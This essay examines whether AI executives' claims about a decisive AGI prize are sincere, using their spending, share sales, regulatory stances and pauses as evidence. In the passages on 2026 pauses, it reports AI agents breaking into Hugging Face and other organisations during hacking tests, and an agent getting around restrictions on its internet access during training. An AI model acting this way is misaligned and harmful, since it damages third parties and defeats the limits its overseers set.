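If Meta spends an extra $200 billion that will be wasted unless the company wins a decisive prize, a 5% chance of winning justifies the spending once the prize is worth more than $4 trillion. With a prize of $10 trillion, the expected payoff is $500 billion, two and a half times the cost. An executive can therefore think the spending is sensible while being 95% sure that the money will be wasted.

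The 5% in this calculation is the chance that the extra spending wins the prize, which is lower than the chance that a prize exists. If Zuckerberg thought the prize had a 5% chance of existing, and that the spending gave Meta a one-in-four chance of winning it, the combined chance would be 1.25% and the prize would have to be worth $16 trillion. But Meta can also use its chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos. If that recovered half the money, the prize would need to be worth only $8 trillion.

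So the spending fits an executive who thinks the claim is 5% likely to be true almost as well as one who thinks it is 90% likely. Zuckerberg's remark is more informative, because he openly described a bet that might fail. He also based the bet on when superintelligence might arrive, which did not require assuming that the first company to build it would keep its lead.

The risk of bankruptcy an executive accepts could be further evidence, because someone who believes in a decisive prize would take some gambles that someone who expects to share the market would refuse. Suppose a company can buy extra computing power that raises its chance of coming first from 20% to 30% if it survives, but carries a 20% risk of bankruptcy. If coming first is worth $10 trillion and coming second is worth nothing, the purchase raises the company's expected value from $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion. If coming first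 is worth $2 trillion and any other place is worth $1.5 trillion, the purchase lowers it from $1.6 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

Dario Amodei says he refuses gambles of this kind. EconoTimes reports that at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed nine times in ten. He said that buying too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. This caution fits his forecast of three or four surviving companies better than it fits a race that only one can win. But this is his own account of Anthropic's planning, and an executive who firmly believed in a single winner would also need to keep the company solvent long enough to win.

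### Whose money is at risk

Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Anthropic wasted $100 billion, the founders' shares would lose about $10 billion in value, and other people would lose the rest. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, so $200 billion of waste would cost him about $26 billion.

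Someone who owns a small part of a company takes the same small part of its gains and losses, so a small stake does not by itself make a bad bet attractive. The incentive changes when the company has creditors, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Lenders and suppliers bear any further losses, while shareholders keep most of the gain if the bet succeeds.

Anthropic relies heavily on such creditors. According to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026), it had nearly $230 billion available after its share sale. That is about a quarter of its commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment from the chip maker Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic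 stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November. The purchase suggests that Broadcom expects strong demand for AI. But Broadcom earns money on the equipment it supplies, so it can gain from Anthropic's growth even if Anthropic never pulls ahead of its competitors.

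### Options that chief executives failed to exercise

Executives' decisions about their own wealth are more revealing, and economists have a method for inferring beliefs from them. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate, 2005) examined share options held by the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date.

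A chief executive who can buy shares at $50 when they trade at $83.50 makes $33.50 per share if she exercises the option and sells. If she waits and the price falls below $50, she may get nothing. An investor with many other holdings might reasonably wait. But a chief executive already depends on the company for her salary, her reputation and much of her savings, so she would usually do better to sell and invest the money elsewhere. If she keeps waiting, she probably expects the shares to do unusually well.

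Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if, at least twice, they kept stock options with five years left to run when the share price was at least 67% above the exercise price. These executives might have had good inside information, but on average they earned no more by waiting than they would have by investing in the S&P 500.

The overconfident executives also invested differently. They invested more when the company had plenty of cash and cut back when they would have had to sell new shares to pay for a project. Malmendier and Tate argue that this is because these executives thought the market undervalued their companies, so selling shares seemed to them like selling for less than the shares were worth.

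### What Anthropic's founders sold

Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares at $83 in the November 2026 offering, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they sold a little under $2 billion of stock, about 1.3% of their combined stakes, which Reuters valued at nearly $150 billion. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to 1.70 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, which would make the fraction sold 1.4%.

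If we apply Malmendier and Tate's method simply, people who keep almost 99% of their shares must be very confident. But founders who sell much of their stake in an initial public offering tend to frighten buyers and lower the price, so the seven had a reason to sell little whatever they believed. They also agreed not to sell more for up to 365 days, although some of their shares may become available for sale after about 180 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

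Each founder seems to have wanted a particular sum, since 3,378,378 shares at $74, the middle of the price range that Anthropic first announced, come to almost exactly $250 million. Someone who picks a round amount of cash is probably providing for a family or spreading risk, neither of which requires predicting the share price.

The founders could probably have sold more. They were the only existing shareholders who planned to sell, and Anthropic itself intended to issue about 801 million new shares (凤凰网, *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元*, 2026). When demand proved strong, the company issued 956 million (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The founders did not increase their own sales, even though the price had risen above the planned range. They also didn't need to hold shares to keep control, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from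 a separate share with no claim on profits (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

The founders also have a tax reason to hold the shares they plan to donate. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, and Americans who donate shares that have risen in value generally avoid tax on the gain. If each founder keeps the remaining 20%, worth about $4 billion, a sale of $280 million is about 7% of what she keeps, which looks less negligible than 1.4% of her full stake.

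In the prospectus, Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they are not yet a costly signal. If the founders keep their word, they have less reason to exaggerate for personal luxury. They would still want a high share price, because each extra dollar per share would add about $1.4 billion to what they could give away.

A founder could also believe strongly in a decisive prize and make this small sale without much regret. If Anthropic were worth $15 trillion with a decisive prize and $1 trillion without one, the offer price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, would imply a less than 4% chance of a decisive prize. A founder who privately put the chance at 50% would value the company at $8 trillion and each share at about $443. He would be selling shares worth $1.5 billion to him for $280 million, but keeping shares he valued at over $100 billion.

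The company's share sale is harder to reconcile with such a belief. By that founder's reckoning, Anthropic sold new shares worth $424 billion for $79 billion. Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives avoided selling shares they thought the market undervalued, and Anthropic was not short of money. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by the figures Mowshowitz quotes. It could also have borrowed more, since its riskier debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5%, which would seem cheap to someone who expected the shares to become five times as valuable. But debt would have raised the risk of bankruptcy, and Anthropic had large bills coming. The sale is modest evidence that its leaders did not think the market had badly underestimated a decisive prize.

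OpenAI is only a rough comparison because it is private and does not have to publish what each executive sells. In October 2025 CNBC reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion. Employees may have sold less than the limit because many expected the price to rise, or simply because they had enough cash already. They had also waited longer for a chance to sell than they would have at a listed company. Sam Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so the method cannot be applied to him.

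Anthropic's founders will provide better evidence in 2027. Executives of listed American companies generally have to report their share sales within two business days. If the founders sell soon after they are allowed to, and do not give the money away, it will be hard to believe they expect a decisive prize.

### Advertising and entertainment

Some critics think OpenAI's consumer products show that the company doubts AGI is near. In September 2025 it released Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that a company that expected its technology to take over much of the economy soon would not try to earn money from such videos. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had described in 2024 as a last resort.

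The critics have a reasonable point about timing. An advertising business takes years to build and earns most of its profits late. If OpenAI's leaders were sure that AGI would arrive within two years and bring the winner nearly everything, those later profits would hardly matter to them, and the engineers building the advertising business would be more useful in research.

When people complained about Sora, Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that could do science, and that almost all of its research effort still went into AGI. This argument works if a product funds more computing power than it uses. Advertisements probably do, because OpenAI can show them beside answers it was already giving away. Sora fits the argument less well, because making video takes a lot of computing power and OpenAI launched the app free of charge. Sora could still have helped research indirectly,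 since OpenAI regards video models as a way to teach AI how the physical world behaves.

Anthropic's accounts show how products can pay for research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on computing power to serve customers and received $16.3 billion from them. It spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic wrote that it lacked the computing power to meet demand, so moving $1 billion of computing from research to customers might have brought in almost $7 billion at the same revenue per dollar of computing.

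A company might give up this much immediate revenue for research even if its executives didn't expect anyone to win a decisive prize. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that cut its research would soon have little to sell.

These choices are mainly evidence about whether executives think AGI is near. They are weaker evidence about whether executives expect a lasting lead, though OpenAI's interest in advertising suggests some doubt. Advertisers pay for a large and loyal audience, and a company builds that kind of advantage when it is unsure that better technology will keep competitors away. Such doubt is compatible with some belief in a decisive prize, since an executive who gave it a 30% chance would still be wise to build other advantages.

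### Whether a believer would stop alone

If the first company to build AGI wins everything, pausing for even a few weeks could lose a company the prize. OpenAI paused several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

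In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which the models used tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

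Shelving a release is weak evidence against belief in a decisive prize, because a company that expects AI to speed up its own research might prefer to keep its best model to itself. The September pause is stronger evidence. Models that cannot use tools cannot run experiments or do much other research, so the pause interrupted the process that is supposed to produce a runaway lead. OpenAI also set no end date, saying it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

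OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and by November California was suing over the attack. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale after the incident, according to WGCU, although Yeni Şafak reports that the company first wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. A cautious company would probably have paused under that pressure whatever its leaders thought about AGI.

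A believer in a decisive prize might also pause alone if the danger came from her own model. Suppose she values winning at 100, losing to a competitor at 0, and losing control of AI at minus 100. If she continues, she has a 10% chance of losing control and, if she keeps control, a 40% chance of winning, for an expected value of 26. If she pauses to fix the model, those chances fall to 2% and 35%, for an expected value of about 32, so she should pause.

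If a competitor will take the same risk in her place, the chance of someone losing control stays at 10% even if she stops. The pause is then worth only 21.5, and she should continue. Her belief in the prize is the same in both cases, but her decision changes because stopping no longer makes the world safer.

Anthropic used this second argument in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while others raced ahead.

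The condition makes sense for a company that believes in a decisive prize. A company that is six months ahead can pause for three months and keep its lead, but one that is level with its competitors would lose the prize by pausing. The condition also makes sense for a company that expects to share the market. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so a six-month pause could cost it a large part of its sales even if it could still catch up with every competitor afterwards. Anthropic also introduced the new policy in the year it was preparing to sell shares, when a promise to stop would have been awkward. The policy is therefore weak evidence of belief in a decisive prize, because ordinary commercial caution could also explain it.

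The policy still allows smaller sacrifices. In August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into other organisations. It warned in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

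Amodei made a broader promise when he opened trading in Anthropic's shares on 19 November. He said the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about competitors. If Anthropic finds a serious danger in a new model while a competitor is level with it, he will have to choose between that promise and the February policy. A long pause would suggest he does not expect a few months to decide the future of the industry, or that he fears losing control of AI more than losing the race.

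## Whether the claim changes with the audience and the speaker's interests

If executives choose their claims for effect, those claims should change when their audience or their company's needs change. Sam Altman is a good test case, because his position on regulation has changed direction twice since 2023. Anthropic is another, because its leaders called for slower AI development twice in 2026 while preparing to sell shares.

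### Altman on regulation

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety rules. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous".

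Self-interest can explain both positions. In 2023 OpenAI had the best model, so licensing would mostly have held back companies trying to catch up, although Altman asked senators to spare start-ups and open-source projects. By 2025 several competitors had models about as good, and a delay could have put OpenAI behind them. The audience had changed too, and each time Altman's position roughly matched the chair's. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the first hearing, was open to licensing, while Ted Cruz, who chaired the second, wanted very little regulation.

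Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind about licences because of new evidence, but self-interest and politics explain the change somewhat better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, which made delay look riskier than it had in 2023. People had also used GPT-4 and similar models for two years without a catastrophe. But the models had become more capable, and that month Altman wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." If he wanted licences in 2023 because very powerful AI would be dangerous, he should have wanted them more once he thought it was near.

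Altman also said different things in different places within a month. Eight days after the 2023 hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Nothing important about AI had changed since the hearing, but the proposed rules were different. He had asked senators to license the most powerful systems, while the EU was considering duties that could have covered products OpenAI already sold. Someone could honestly support licensing and oppose those duties, though that combination would also have burdened OpenAI the least.

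In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This time the evidence had clearly changed, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Trump administration had opposed such rules since 2025, so OpenAI was not simply telling the government what it wanted to hear. But after the break-in OpenAI needed to look responsible, and a national law could override the state laws it had been trying to escape since March 2025. Support for a law strict enough to delay its own models would be better evidence of conviction than support for national rules in general.

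### Altman on AGI

Altman has also changed how he talks about AGI more than once. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reports that in late 2024 he said AGI might arrive in 2025, and that by the following summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". By January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Altman had said that the world was already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence.

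Altman made his remark about the term AGI in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found a smaller improvement than they had expected. He may have become less confident. Goldman also describes a commercial reason for caution. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose some access to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft was pressing to remove that clause. While the two companies were arguing over the clause, Altman had good reason not to use the word loosely.

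Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation. Tegmark said it was smarter for AI companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". He was accusing Altman of playing down AGI in public, whereas most critics accuse Altman of exaggerating it. No record of such private talks from that summer has become public. Altman also told reporters that August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, while OpenAI was arranging for its employees to sell shares, which counts against Tegmark's charge.

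Altman had already told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", in the same month that he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build it. His doubts about the term therefore don't show that he had come to doubt the technology.

Altman's record makes any single statement of his about AGI or regulation less reliable, but it doesn't show which version he believes. None of these statements is about whether the first company to build AGI would keep its lead.

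### Leaders with different businesses

Leaders' claims about AGI tend to match how their companies earn money. Altman and Dario Amodei, whose companies depend on having the best models, describe it as very near. Satya Nadella, whose company rents computing power to many AI developers, sees no winner-take-all market.

Demis Hassabis works for Google, which can fund his research from advertising profits, so he has less need to excite investors. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reports, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, that one or two breakthroughs might still be missing, and that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade. Amodei told an audience there that AI would do the work of all software developers within a year and "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Hassabis's definition of AGI is demanding and includes the creativity of the greatest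 scientists and artists, but Nobel-level research is close to that standard, so the two men do disagree about timing.

Jensen Huang led Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, until November 2026, when the company announced that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Bell (2026), in *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, reports that he had recently been caught up in an international scandal, so his departure probably had little to do with his opinions about AGI.

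Two months earlier, Huang had told a conference in Los Angeles that AI was already superintelligent at some specific tasks. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ* reports that he also said the race between countries would depend on how widely each one used AI, as well as on who built the strongest model first. Later that week he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accused AI leaders who warned of doom of ulterior motives.

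These opinions suit a chip seller. If AI is already powerful, customers should buy chips now. If the first to build the strongest model doesn't automatically win, companies that are behind should keep buying. And if there is no danger, nobody needs to slow down. Exame's *CEO da empresa mais valiosa do mundo vê 'zero chance'* (2026) points out that any slowdown would directly threaten Nvidia's results.

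Huang's tone also hardened when a slowdown became more likely. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That is compatible with his later figure of 0%, since a company could lose control of a model without ending the world. But in the weeks between the two statements, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

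If each of these five leaders had an even chance of holding a view that suited his company, all five would do so only one time in 32. The match is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because an observer who already knows a leader's view can usually find some way in which it suits his company. The match is still probably not a coincidence. A leader's business may have shaped his beliefs, or he may have chosen a business that fitted them.

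Whether the belief or the business came first seems to differ from person to person. Hassabis was working towards AGI before he had a company, and Altman was writing about superhuman AI before he helped found OpenAI. Before a decisive AGI prize became a common subject of interviews, Nvidia had sold graphics chips for decades and Nadella had run Microsoft's cloud business. Those businesses may have influenced what their leaders think.

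An outsider could easily assume that Yann LeCun's business interests shaped his opinion of large language models, the technology behind systems such as ChatGPT. He told attendees at Davos that these models would never reach human-level intelligence and that Meta's exclusive focus on them had contributed to his decision to leave. After leaving Meta, he founded a company that takes a different approach. His opinion now helps that company, but he already held it when he founded the company.

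### Amodei on a lasting lead

Amodei is an exception to this pattern on the most important part of the claim, that nobody can catch the leader. A company with the best models should want investors to believe this. Anthropic came close to telling them this in its 2023 pitch deck, when it was small and behind. But by February 2026, as Anthropic was becoming one of the strongest companies in the industry, Amodei was forecasting that three or four firms would survive.

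New evidence explains Amodei's forecast better than fundraising does, though concern about competition law may have contributed. Competitors had repeatedly matched one another's best models within weeks or months, which is good evidence against a lasting lead. Anthropic was no longer a long shot in 2026, but the bolder, single-winner prediction would still have been very valuable to it, because investors would have applied it to a company near the front. A market leader does have to worry about competition law, and fear of lawsuits could explain why the prediction was missing from the prospectus. It doesn't explain why Amodei rejected the prediction on a podcast four months before Anthropic filed for its share sale.

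Anthropic's statements to lawmakers in 2026 are compatible with this forecast. Its policy paper on China was about a lead for the United States, which several American companies could share.

### The June call for a pause

Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, after investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, took the filing as a sign that Anthropic meant to sell shares before OpenAI. On 4 June, Anthropic published its essay on recursive self-improvement and said the world should have the option of pausing AI development.

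Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic would pause only if several leading companies in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". She adds that the timing made some observers suspect the company was trying to stir up excitement before the share sale.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made that accusation directly. The Executive Brief quotes him as calling the proposal an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" that was "perfectly timed for the IPO". In his view, Anthropic wanted to hurry ahead while blaming less careful companies for the hurry.

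He is right that a conditional offer can be very cheap. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, and a two-year pause would delay all its profits by two years. If investors want a return of 15% a year, the delay would cut its value by about 24%, or $366 billion. But if there is only a 5% chance that everyone agrees to pause, making the offer costs Anthropic about $18 billion on average. Publicity that raised the value of its shares by 1.2% would cover that.

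However, the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Marcus himself writes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark have followed the same routine of "scare, hype, release" since 2019, when all three worked at OpenAI and it announced that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. If they have been giving such warnings for seven years, the share sale can't be why they started, though it could have influenced when they published this one. The 2019 warning also involved a financial interest, since the following month OpenAI changed its structure to attract investors.

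Publishing the essay also carried some legal risk. During the quiet period, between filing to sell shares and selling them, American law restricts what a company may say to promote them. Companies can generally keep publishing ordinary factual information, but the usual exemption doesn't cover forecasts by a company that is not yet listed. In an August post that DeLong (2026) republished in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, Marcus observed that Anthropic kept reporting on safety even though the quiet period limited what it could say. A cynic would reply that safety was the only subject the company could still use to attract attention.

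### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out three steps proposed by Anthropic's CEO. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks in its offices and let them publish unfavourable findings. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow its research. The second would need the American government to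 exempt the companies from competition law.

Some critics thought Amodei's request would help Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, while preparing its share sale and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the companies already there. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* quotes Huang's complaint that companies calling for a slowdown wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He meant liability for harm, but his complaint also fits Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law, since regulators usually treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a cartel.

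A chief executive who asks for a slowdown weeks before selling shares could also be read as speaking against his own interest. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the essay might lead Anthropic's banks to lower the valuation or postpone the offering. In the same article, Brad Gerstner, whose firm had co-led Anthropic's latest funding round, was unworried and said that the market "knows how to price risk".

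A slowdown could have hurt or helped Anthropic, depending on what happened to its competitors. Suppose the first company to build AGI wins the whole prize and Anthropic has a 50% chance of being that company. If everyone slows down and the prize arrives two years later, it is worth 24% less today. Anthropic would be worse off unless the slowdown raised its chance of winning to at least 66%. If the agreement made its lead so secure that the chance rose to 80%, the expected value of its prize would rise by about a fifth. It could also spend less on research, though it would still owe its cloud suppliers for computers it might not need.

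The reactions of other companies give a little more evidence. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all praised the essay, though Musk's company was behind and might have had more to lose from a freeze. Praise carried little risk for them, because a slowdown on this scale needed governments to agree. Donald Trump soon rejected the idea, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amazon declined to support an industry-wide slowdown. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), so it should have welcomed anything that clearly raised Anthropic's value. But Amazon also rents out computing power, and a slowdown would reduce demand for that.

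Amodei's earlier statements are better evidence that he was responding to events. In January 2026, he wrote that governments should start by requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay he said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". So he had said what would change his mind before Anthropic filed for its share sale. In September he named two things that had changed it: AI's growing role in building better AI, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He had no control over when that attack happened.

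On 19 November, after Anthropic had sold its shares, he also repeated his promise to pace the company's work. He would have had less reason to do so if he had wanted only to increase demand for the offering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve". Anthropic still benefited from a high share price, so the repetition is modest evidence of his sincerity.

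The price investors paid is weak evidence, because nobody knows what they would have paid without the warnings. It valued Anthropic well below the $2 trillion discussed in early October, The Tech Portal notes. But it was above the company's price range, and the shares opened 34% higher still.

Marcus's charge is strongest against the June proposal, which committed Anthropic to nothing and came three days after the company filed. The September essay is better evidence of sincere concern, because Amodei had said in advance what would persuade him and accepted some outside scrutiny without waiting for competitors. But the essay is about danger and speed, so someone who expected several companies to share the market could also have written it.

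### A study that could settle more

One well-timed statement proves little about a company that often warns about AI and often raises money. If Anthropic published major warnings at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one falling within a week of any given financial event would be about 21%. With five well-spaced events in a year, the chance that at least one of them had a warning within a week would be about 69%.

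A systematic study could tell us more than arguing over single examples. Researchers would first decide which executives, years and kinds of statement to include, such as interviews, speeches, testimony, blog posts and legal filings. They would then collect every statement that qualified, not just the famous ones, which are often the most extreme. For each statement, they would record the date and whether the audience was investors, recruits, lawmakers or the general public.

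Two readers should independently score how strongly each statement claims that AGI is near, that it is valuable, and that the first company to build it will keep its lead. The scale might run from 0, for a speaker who denies the claim, to 4, for one who says it "will" happen. They should record silence separately, since an executive who doesn't mention a lasting lead has not denied it. Comparing the two readers' scores would show whether the scale is clear enough to use.

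The scorers should not know when each statement was made. Someone who suspects that executives exaggerate before funding rounds may read an ambiguous sentence as bolder if they know it came just before a round. Researchers would also have to remove names, sums of money and references to particular models. They could check whether this had worked by asking the scorers to guess the dates.

They could then compare the scores before and after funding rounds, share sales and votes on AI laws. Executives of other companies would provide a baseline, because news about AI affects everyone. If Altman's average score rose by 0.6 before an OpenAI funding round while his competitors' rose by 0.4, only the remaining 0.2 could reflect OpenAI's need for money. Votes would be a better test than funding rounds, because a company chooses when to raise money but can't choose when the Senate votes.

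The number of events would limit what the study could find. With 50 funding rounds, and scores that typically moved by one point for unrelated reasons, researchers could reliably detect an average shift of about 0.4 points but would often miss a smaller one. Executives talk much less about a lasting lead than about timing, so there might be too few statements to test that part of the claim at all.

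If claims rose before funding rounds and fell afterwards, with no matching change in the evidence about AI, strategy would be the most likely explanation. If claims followed technical progress whatever the audience, that would be evidence of sincerity. Unchanging claims would be harder to interpret, because an executive who always exaggerates would produce the same steady scores as an honest one.

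Somebody may already have carried out a study like this, but neither side in the argument over the 2026 statements appears to cite one.
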